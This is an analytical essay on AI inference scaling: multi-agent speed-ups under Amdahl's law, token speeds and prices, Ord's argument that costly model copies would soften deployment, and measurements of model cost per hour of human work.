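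Rance and colleagues define an attractor as a group of similar answers that a method rarely leaves once it arrives. On average, 53.8% of runs entered one within the first four rounds. Staying in an attractor is useful when it contains the right answer, but otherwise the method uses its remaining compute to repeat a mistake.

Switching between models at random cut the share of runs that got stuck early by 21.2 percentage points. The share of problems on which a correct answer appeared at some stage was 3.3 points higher than with 60 independent attempts. But the mixed runs also abandoned correct answers more often, so random switching did not improve the final answers. A schedule that balanced exploration against staying with the strongest model raised final accuracy by about two points.

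Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models, and their methods received no outside feedback, so the results may not carry over to an agent that can run code and see what fails. Still, Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in commercial agents that had such feedback. After some point, those agents would have done better to start over.

Serial reasoning seems to work best when the method is clear but hard to carry out, and separate attempts when the hard part is choosing the method. Hard research problems probably involve both difficulties, so it is useful to alternate between parallel and serial work. Many copies of a model try different approaches, a checker keeps the promising ones, and each of those gets its own long chain of reasoning.

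### Splitting a problem among agents

Agents can also divide a problem into parts, and here the serial portion sets a hard limit. Suppose one agent would take one unit of time to do all the work, and a share s of the work must happen in sequence. That share takes time s however many agents there are. The rest, 1 − s, takes (1 − s) ÷ N if N agents divide it perfectly. This gives Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

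**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

If 5% of the work is serial, 100 agents finish about 17 times faster than one. With 10,000 agents, the number used in one run on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the speed-up is about 20 times, and no number of agents could raise it above 20. To finish 1,000 times faster, a team would need to reduce the serial share to below 0.1%.

The law assumes that cooperation has no overhead. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a coordination efficiency E, which in effect replaces N agents with N × E. At 50% efficiency, ten agents on the same task finish about 4 times as fast as one agent, instead of 7. With 10,000 agents the loss is negligible, because serial work takes up most of the time. But a fixed E may overstate the speedup of large teams, since overhead can grow with the number of agents.

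Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how close teams of one to five agents come to Amdahl's limit on coding projects with 20 subtasks each. They varied how many subtasks depended on others, and either assigned the subtasks in advance or let the agents choose. The median speed-up was 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 when agents organised themselves, so the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same files at the same time, overwrote each other's work and started subtasks before the parts they depended on were ready.

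On the mostly serial projects, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent but finished only 1.13 times faster.

Larger teams communicate more. A team of 16 has 120 possible pairs, and a team of 10,000 has about 50 million. In 1,902 trials with up to 16 agents, Destefanis and Aste found that the number of messages at first grew almost with the square of team size. Much of this came from an early round of introductions, and in the largest teams the growth levelled off as agents switched to broadcasting messages to everyone. Shared files cut the tokens that eight agents wrote by about 42% on work that needed a lot of discussion, but added overhead on work that needed little.

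More communication did not guarantee agreement. In one project, eight agents each handled one step of a calculation. All ten trials failed because the agents never settled whether to round at every step or once at the end. They discussed it in every trial, but the decision fell between two agents' responsibilities and neither made it. A single agent doing the whole calculation would not have had to coordinate that decision with another agent.

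*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total compute. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent solved more than about 45% of the time.

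Kim and colleagues held total compute fixed, so each agent in a team had less than an agent working alone. Their results show when it is worth dividing a budget, and probably understate what a developer could gain by giving every agent a full budget. But more compute would not obviously stop errors from spreading. Errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked independently and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator that checked their work.

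How agents are coordinated also matters. Destefanis and Aste found that merely telling one agent it was in charge brought no reliable improvement. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which specialised agents communicate only through set channels and pass their results to a coordinator that combines them. These rules limit how fast the number of messages grows, but they do not remove the serial share of the work.

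Sometimes the serial part is work that a person must do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work in which agents do the routine parts and a human makes the judgements that nobody has made before. If those judgements take up 5% of the work, the speedup is again limited to 20 times. The paper contrasts this with Gustafson's law, under which extra agents can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. Amdahl's limit therefore applies only when a developer puts many copies on one problem. METR has modelled similar diminishing returns to adding agents in AI research.

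### How fast one chain can run

The serial part of a task takes as long as the model needs to write it, so faster chips and software shorten it even where adding more chips does not. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second at standard speed. Its fast mode is roughly 2.5 times quicker.

Specialised hardware can run models faster still. The chipmaker Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which spend less time moving data to and from memory. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that these processors run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, about 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI first offered this service to a small group of customers in August 2026. By October, Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet were aiming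 for 3,000 tokens a second, according to *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026).

| Tokens a second | Example | Tokens in a day | Time to write 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Claude Opus 5, standard | 4.6 million | 5.3 hours |
| 132 | Claude Opus 5, fast mode | 11 million | 2.1 hours |
| 750 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, maximum | 65 million | 22 minutes |
| 3,000 | Gimlet and Cerebras target | 259 million | 6 minutes |

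Even at 3,000 tokens a second, one chain would produce about one part in 33,000 of the illustrative fleet's output. Its share of the chips would be larger, because fast service uses hardware less efficiently. Chips produce the most tokens when they serve many users at once, but each user then waits longer for the next token.

Prices reflect this, though the premium has shrunk. When Anthropic launched fast mode for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged $150 per million output tokens instead of the standard $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. With Opus 4.8 in May, the fast-mode price fell from six times the standard price to twice, according to claudefa.st's user guide, *Fast mode*. By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* page listed Fable 5.2 at $80 per million output tokens. At that price, a chain writing 150 tokens a second would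 cost about $43 an hour, plus the cost of input tokens, so spending thousands of dollars an hour on one problem means running many chains.

Fast service may also become easier to supply. In November 2026 Cerebras began using ordinary graphics chips to read prompts and its own processors only to write output. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that this yields five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed.

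A chain can also reach the model's length limits. Opus 5 accepts up to 1 million tokens of input and writes at most 128,000 in one response, which takes about 40 minutes at standard speed. Unless the record is shortened, the total work grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, because each new token draws on everything before it. Agents get past the limit by summarising, as in AISI's experiments, or by discarding old reasoning, as Metel and colleagues do. Both methods may remove information the model later needs.

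AISI's rough rule was that a week of skilled human work takes billions of tokens. Writing 1 billion in a single chain would take about seven months at Opus 5's standard speed and 15 days at 750 tokens a second. A real run would be much shorter, because AISI's totals include tokens the model reads, which chips process far faster than the tokens it writes. But a model that has to write most of the tokens needs either very fast hardware or a way to divide the work.

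An agent may have to wait for a program to compile, a model to train or a person to reply, and generating tokens faster doesn't shorten these waits. If a ten-hour task includes two hours of waiting, going from 53 to 750 tokens a second shortens it to about two and a half hours, and even infinitely fast chips could only shorten it to two. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei listed the speed of the outside world among the limits on his country of geniuses, since cells and animals grow at their own pace however intelligent the researcher is.

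Agents can run experiments side by side when none depends on another's result. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes AI searching through more training algorithms than human researchers could explore by hand. A large fleet suits this kind of search because many candidates can train at once. When each experiment depends on the last, a developer can still save time by running every possible follow-up in advance. Ten one-day experiments with two possible outcomes each would normally take ten days in sequence. Running every branch at once takes one day but requires 1,023 experiments.

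## The argument that costly copies remove the deployment overhang

Ord's argument that costly copies would soften the arrival of the first very capable systems appeared in an essay for Forethought in February 2025 and in a revised report that October. It has four premises:

1. New capability comes mainly from spending more compute on each task, and much less from models that do better with the same compute.
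2. The inference fleet does not grow on release day.
3. So the number of copies falls in proportion. If each task takes 100 times more compute, the fleet runs 1% as many copies.
4. The first human-level systems may then cost as much as human workers, or more, so their owner cannot immediately turn profits into more copies.

If all four hold, deployment causes a smaller shock, and people get some warning because the systems exist for a while before they change the economy.

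### How far the number of copies falls

The 1% in premise 3 is relative to an equally capable model that got its ability from pre-training, which would also cost more to run. According to the appendix to the Forethought essay, developers who want to minimise training compute usually split a tenfold increase in that compute evenly between more weights and more data. Each then grows about threefold, and so does the cost of every token.

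Under Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference is then worth about 25 times more pre-training compute, which would make each token of the pre-trained rival take about five times as much compute. On the same fleet, the model that relies on inference could therefore run about a twentieth as many copies as the rival, instead of the hundredth it could run if their tokens took equal compute. However, the rival's developer would have needed 25 times more training compute, and probably more chips to supply it, which could then run more copies and widen the gap.

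Premise 2 is roughly true for a single day but not over a few years. In the October report, Ord notes that bigger data centres and better algorithms may already have given leading companies 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that served GPT-4. That growth would offset a hundredfold rise in compute per task, so a new model could launch with about as many copies as GPT-4 did. The fall in premise 3 is relative to the number of copies the fleet could otherwise have run. A developer can also take chips from older models or from customers, so even on release day the new model's share of the fleet is partly the developer's choice.

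### Fewer copies or slower ones

Ord adds in a footnote that it might be better to think of the systems as slower rather than fewer. Amodei described millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If they needed 100 times more inference to reach the same ability, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Either way, the fleet would do a hundredth as much human-equivalent work each day.

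The right description depends on whether the extra compute is serial or parallel. Suppose a task used to take one copy ten minutes. If the copy must write a chain of thought 100 times longer, the task takes about 17 hours, and the illustrative fleet still has 2 million tasks under way. If the extra compute goes into 100 parallel attempts, the task still takes ten minutes, but the fleet can handle only 20,000 tasks at a time. The difference matters when the work must be done quickly, such as breaking into a network before its defenders react.

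### When a copy costs as much as a worker

Premise 4 concerns the cost ratio, the inference cost of a task divided by what a person would earn for doing it. Suppose a person earns $50 an hour and a copy that does the same work costs $1 an hour to run, a ratio of 0.02. If customers pay the human rate, each hour of the copy's work earns enough to run 50 copies for the next hour. Ord's worry about purely pre-trained systems was that profits would pay for more chips, which would run more copies, which would earn more profits.

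At 100 times the compute, the copy costs $100 an hour and the ratio is 2. Each hour of work pays for only half an hour more, so the loop cannot start without outside money. Ord thought there might even be an initial period in which human-level systems cost more than equivalent human labour. Researchers could then study these systems and show them to policymakers before companies found it worthwhile to use them widely.

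AI systems are much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so Ord suggests asking the question job by job. A new model could be cheaper than people in one occupation and more expensive in another at the same time. The next section tests premise 4 against measured costs per hour of human work. The following section covers how quickly prices fall, which determines how long the shortage of copies in premise 3 would last.

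### The same conclusion from o3's price

Another version of the argument starts from the cost of o3, which was roughly $3,000 a puzzle at its largest budget. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems no cleverer than people overwhelm them by numbers, which requires human-level systems to be cheap enough to run in the hundreds of millions. If the first such systems cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than expected, the number of copies that could be run falls from 300 million to 300,000.

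Costly copies change which kind of superintelligence is most worrying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished minds that think like people but faster, large groups of minds that achieve more together than any could alone, and minds that think better than any person. The cost of copies makes the first two less likely at the start, but it doesn't rule out the third, in the form of a small number of very capable systems.

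The price of o3's record run is weak evidence that costly copies remove the deployment overhang. Most of the money paid for repeated attempts that added only about 12 percentage points to the score of the $26 run. People who made this version of the argument also knew that inference was getting cheaper, perhaps by tenfold a year, and at that rate the price would fall by a factor of 1,000 in three years.

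### Returns to reinforcement learning

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, that new capability comes mainly from more compute per task. Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training had stalled and that developers had turned to reinforcement learning to teach models better reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a fixed length of reasoning, and it can also teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the second effect was much larger in the first reasoning models. In Ord's example, the trained model could productively use chains of thought about 30 times longer than before. The extra training added only about 1% to the cost of making the model, but getting the full benefit multiplied the cost of every task by 30.

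Ord then estimated how much reinforcement learning it would take to replace that extra inference. On OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to about 66%, while 100 times more inference raised it by about 60 points. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases to gain the same number of points, so matching 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

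Two other comparisons fit this estimate. In a chart from o3's launch, accuracy on another version of the AIME test rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold. o3 also used about ten times o1's reinforcement-learning compute and matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens.

Developers started with so little reinforcement learning that the early increases barely raised total training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. An improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would need about a million times more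 reinforcement learning, which is infeasible. That would leave more inference at deployment as the main way to turn compute into better results.

Epoch AI agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by making outputs longer, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. It doubted the factor of 10,000 because the o1 chart contains little data and better algorithms can change the slope. In one much smaller-scale study, one reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable tests. Doubling the slope on Ord's chart would make each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning help about as much as a tenfold increase in inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while that was a small part of its costs.

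The exchange rate also cannot hold everywhere. If it did, a version of Grok 4 with a ten-thousandth of the reinforcement learning could match the finished model by thinking 100 times longer. That is hard to believe, since Ord himself says reinforcement learning is what lets a model benefit from very long reasoning. The estimate makes most sense for models already well trained to reason.

Results from 2024 and 2025 mostly fit premise 1. Epoch AI found that progress in capabilities sped up over the same few months in which developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens, so the causes are hard to separate. One index showed no speed-up: the one based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their training at such restricted conditions, but the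 result also fits the view that the gains depended on larger budgets.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of progress of OpenAI's models roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later. But Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that such progress depends on ever-higher spending, and measured costs are a better test of that than slopes on old charts.

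### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published more direct evidence of how much the underlying models had improved. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from pre-training.

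The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower log-perplexity, so longer thinking cannot explain an improvement.

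The record for the first reasoning models supports Ord. The capability index in this table summarises what finished models can do. The figures come from an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
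| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. With almost the same loss as GPT-4o, o3 scored 22 points higher, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The index does not show how much of the gain would remain if o3 had to answer with as few tokens as GPT-4o. Some improvement does come without long reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and neither was a reasoning model, but 3.5 scored 130 and 3.6 scored 133.

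Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

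METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss results for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as support for the view that pre-training had not reached its limit. Ord had assumed in 2025 that pre-trained systems would stay at roughly GPT-5 level or advance only slowly.

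The size of the break is uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. METR also found that other measures of overall capability do not show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which pretraining loss does not measure.

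The break may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once and quickly trained larger models on chips it already had. If gw is right, some of the gains came from larger models whose tokens cost more, and the gains may slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

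Evidence from Anthropic makes it less likely that size explains most of the progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress, or getting more from the same compute, has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. Modest training compute limits how many weights a model can have, and therefore how much each token costs.

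Better training data can improve a model without adding weights. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, so the split may differ for frontier models.

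### Answers without written reasoning

A September 2026 test comes closest to checking premise 1 directly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out any reasoning, on 31 benchmarks that need only a short answer and 6 that need a longer one. The model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5.

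The estimate for Astra depends on a strong assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the test had too few hard questions to show where it fails. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which cut the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. On the 16 benchmarks where they could measure a horizon properly, the median was 2 to 3 minutes.

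The plain scores are more reliable. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on a short-answer version of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with 28%. The two models had different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

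The fleet can run more copies of a model that answers such questions immediately, unless each of the model's tokens takes much more compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the model's abilities do not come from longer reasoning alone. Premise 1 therefore describes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 much better than its progress in 2026.

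Suppose an old model would need 100 times its usual inference to match a new model's results. If the improvement comes entirely from longer reasoning, the fleet can run 1% as many copies as before. If better training provides half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, the new model needs only 10 times the old model's usual inference, and the fleet can run 10% as many copies. If better training provides all of the improvement without making the model larger, the number of copies does not fall.

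### Turning costly copies into cheap ones

In both versions of his argument, Ord also describes how expensive inference could produce cheap copies. A developer distils a model's most expensive answers into a new model, gives that model a large inference budget, and repeats the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

Training a network to imitate its own search worked for AlphaGo Zero. Copies of the program played 25,000 games against each other, using search to choose moves, and DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves. The improved network then guided the next round of search. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is about the level of a human professional, so the network itself had learned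 much of the skill.

Ord was unsure whether the process would work for language models, since it might stall after a few rounds or need a larger model each time. In October 2025 Ord wrote that no company had visibly succeeded. If the process does work, a high price per task gives a company a reason to keep a model internal and use it to train a cheaper successor. Outsiders would not see the expensive versions, so they would not get the warning in Ord's argument. Ord expected that the shock would then be more abrupt when the company deployed the final model.

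## Whether frontier models cost more per hour of human work

Premise 4 in Ord's argument is that the first human-level systems may cost as much as the people they could replace. Nobody can yet price a system that does a whole job. But the best models already do tasks that take people hours, and researchers disagree about whether the models' work is getting more expensive.

A model's hourly cost is the price of having it do a task divided by the time a person would need for it. If running a model on a task costs $6 and the task takes an engineer two hours, the model's hourly cost is $3, even if it finishes in ten minutes. The cost ratio is the model's hourly cost divided by the engineer's hourly pay, so for an engineer paid $120 an hour it is 0.025.

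A rising price per task doesn't by itself show that models cost more per hour of human work, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose this year's model does a task that takes a person one hour for $3, and next year's does an eight-hour task for $24. The price per task has grown eightfold, but the hourly cost is still $3, and the same chips still do the same amount of human work. The hourly cost rises only if the price per task grows faster than the length of the tasks.

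Ord noted in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that hardly anyone was asking whether frontier models cost more per hour of human work. Over about seven years, the number of weights in leading models had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens per task about 100,000-fold, which multiply to 400 million times more computation per task. Over the same period, time horizons had grown by a factor of several thousand, from a few seconds to a few hours. Hourly costs would therefore have risen enormously unless better methods and cheaper chips had cut the price of computation by a factor of roughly 100,000, and nobody had checked whether they had.

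### Sweet spots and saturation points

METR's total spending on each model doesn't show whether frontier models cost more per hour of human work. METR wants to find the best performance a model can reach, so it keeps spending until results level off, and sometimes long after. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the budget per task.

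| Budget per task | Time horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 minutes | $12 |
| $2 | 20 minutes | $6 |
| $10 | 1 hour | $10 |
| $100 | 2 hours | $50 |
| $1,000 | 2.5 hours | $400 |

The hourly cost falls at first, because doubling the budget from $1 to $2 quadruples the length of task the agent can handle. After that, each extra dollar buys less. Ord calls the budget with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot, which is $2 in this example. On a chart with logarithmic axes, points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1, so Ord found the sweet spot by sliding such a line until it just touched the model's curve.

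The saturation point is where the plateau begins. Ord placed it at the budget where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%, and acknowledged that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The hypothetical agent reaches it above $100.

On METR's chart, the models' hourly costs at their sweet spots ranged from 40 cents, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. The models cost far more near their plateaus. The table shows Ord's figures, with cost ratios calculated from the $120 rate.

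| Model | Cheaper point on its curve | More expensive point | Cost ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour, at the sweet spot | $13, where the plateau starts | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | $13, for 45-minute tasks | $120, for 2-hour tasks | 0.11 to 1 |
| o3 | $40, at the sweet spot | $350, at its full 1.5-hour horizon | 0.33 to 2.9 |

o3 cost $350 per hour of human work, so a task at the limit of its ability cost about $525, compared with $180 for an engineer. o3 failed at half of such tasks.

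Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend depended partly on spending that could not keep growing. If so, a model would be too expensive to use when it first reached a new time horizon, and practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

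The OpenAI figures are the weakest part of this evidence because METR estimated those prices from what o1 cost, and o1 was unusually expensive. Ord was puzzled by how much OpenAI's reasoning models differed from the rest and warned against relying on the comparison with human pay. A later METR chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap. o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the upward trend, so correcting their prices could flatten it. Epoch AI adds that Ord compared only models that were state of the art when they came out, and so missed how quickly the price of a given ability falls afterwards.

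### Larger tasks and larger budgets

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argued that people were using one name for two trends. Models were using more compute because they were doing larger tasks, and in some cases also using more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Only the second trend can make AI labour uneconomic.

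Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a curve, called a Pareto frontier, that shows the longest time horizon a model could reach at each budget with the best possible set-up. For people the curve is a straight line, since a task twice as long costs twice as much in wages. Greenblatt expects a model's frontier to start out straight too, with spending proportional to task length, and then to bend as the model nears the limit of its ability.

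If the budget is then expressed as a share of human cost, the model's curve rises almost vertically along the straight part, because its share stays the same however long the task. A better model extends that vertical stretch, so it can do longer tasks at the same cost ratio, and developers could repeat that kind of progress many times. Inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense moves right along the curve, towards human cost and eventually past it, which a developer can do only once before the price becomes a problem.

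Greenblatt drew these curves from invented data to illustrate what progress probably looks like. Greenblatt suspected that most of the gains in 2025 were of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more compute relative to human cost. For work that is easy to check, Greenblatt also expects a long period in which extra compute keeps helping but with poor returns, such as eight times the compute for twice the time horizon. Each such doubling would quadruple the cost per hour of human work.

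In the comments on Greenblatt's essay, Ord agreed that there is probably a harmless kind of inference scaling and a troubling kind, but doubted that Greenblatt had distinguished them correctly. In METR's data, the early part of the curves is steeper than Greenblatt drew it. For some models, the time horizon grew with the fifth power of spending or faster. Newer models' curves did not always lie above those of older ones. For example, o1 beat both o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets. Ord also pointed out that the sweet spots and saturation points could become more expensive even when each new curve lay above the last.

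Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when someone cuts off an agent that was working to a larger budget, not the best performance possible at each budget. An agent that holds back its answer until its budget is nearly gone looks useless at every smaller budget, and GPT-5 did this. Ord accepted the point. It undermines any measurement of the sweet spot from that chart, because a model told to spend less might have done the same work for much less money.

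### What successful runs cost

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data prices each run separately instead of using the budget curves. Its author multiplied the tokens in each run by the average of the model's input and output prices, then divided by the human cost of the task given in METR's data. For each model, the author found the median cost ratio across the tasks the model had completed whose human length was 0.79 to 1.29 times its time horizon.

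For the best models, the ratio of model cost to human cost was about 3%, and it had not risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have higher cost ratios than shorter ones, and if anything had lower ones.

The author also asked how quickly progress would have gone if nobody had been willing to pay much. For a task of a given length, one fitted curve gave the probability that a model succeeds, and another gave the probability that a successful run stays under a spending cap. Their product is the probability that a run both succeeds and stays under the cap. The affordable time horizon is the length of the longest task for which this probability is at least 50%.

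The affordable time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. The tighter caps excluded some models and shortened the horizon somewhat, but they barely slowed the trend. If rising spending relative to human pay had driven the progress, the caps would probably have slowed it more.

The reanalysis and Ord's article reach different results, though both start from the same organisation's data. METR fits a single curve to a model's results on tasks of every length, and the time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50% success. A success on a very long task therefore shifts the whole curve towards longer lengths. When the cap on GPT-5's spending rises above $10, most of the new successes are on tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours, and these raise the estimated horizon from about 2 hours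 towards 3.5.

Ord divided the budget per task by the time horizon. The budget has to cover the most expensive long tasks, but the calculation treats it as the price of a task only as long as the horizon. It also assumes that every run spends the full budget. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to produce a time horizon in that range. Across models, the method gives hourly costs of $5 to $59, which is 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon. The error varies so much between models that the apparent upward trend in hourly cost may be noise.

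Ord's figure still shows how much money a buyer must be prepared to risk on each task to reach a given time horizon. It does not measure the average cost of the work, which determines how many copies a fleet can run or how much profit they make.

### What the 3% leaves out

The reanalysis has a selection problem, which its author acknowledges. Models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length, which probably explains why the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. Including failed runs made little difference for most models but raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which incurred high costs on tasks they never solved. At the 80% time horizon, where models complete most tasks and selection matters less, ratios were still well below 1, though o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive.

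Retrying does not fix every failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company allows up to three attempts at each task and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the company will make about three attempts for every success. If a failure costs as much as a success, a model-to-human cost ratio of 3% becomes about 9%.

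The company also has to identify which attempts failed. METR scores its tasks automatically, but most employers can't do that with their own work. If an engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt at a two-hour task, three reviews per success cost about 38% as much as having the engineer do the task. That is four times the cost of the tokens, and adding chips doesn't reduce it.

The human side of the ratio is uncertain too. METR times skilled contractors who lack background knowledge of each task, and it thinks its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would take. An engineer who already knows the code might need 40 minutes for a task that takes an outsider two hours, which would triple the ratio. Other errors make the ratio too high. METR's agents were trying to finish the tasks and had no reason to save money. The reanalysis also had to assume that runs had equal numbers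 of input and output tokens. Agents usually read far more than they write, and reading is cheaper, so that assumption probably overstates the price, although it came reasonably close on a few tasks whose exact cost METR had recorded.

Since these corrections run in both directions, the 3% could easily be 10%, and human review could push the total much higher. But the tokens alone would cost as much as an engineer only if the estimate were more than thirty times too low.

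Tom Cunningham of METR drew a similar conclusion in *Expenditure on Agents* (April 2026). He wrote that agents broadly either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. Returns to spending on agents therefore diminish faster than returns to spending on people. An agent solves many problems cheaply and then stops making progress, while a person paid for another month usually gets further.

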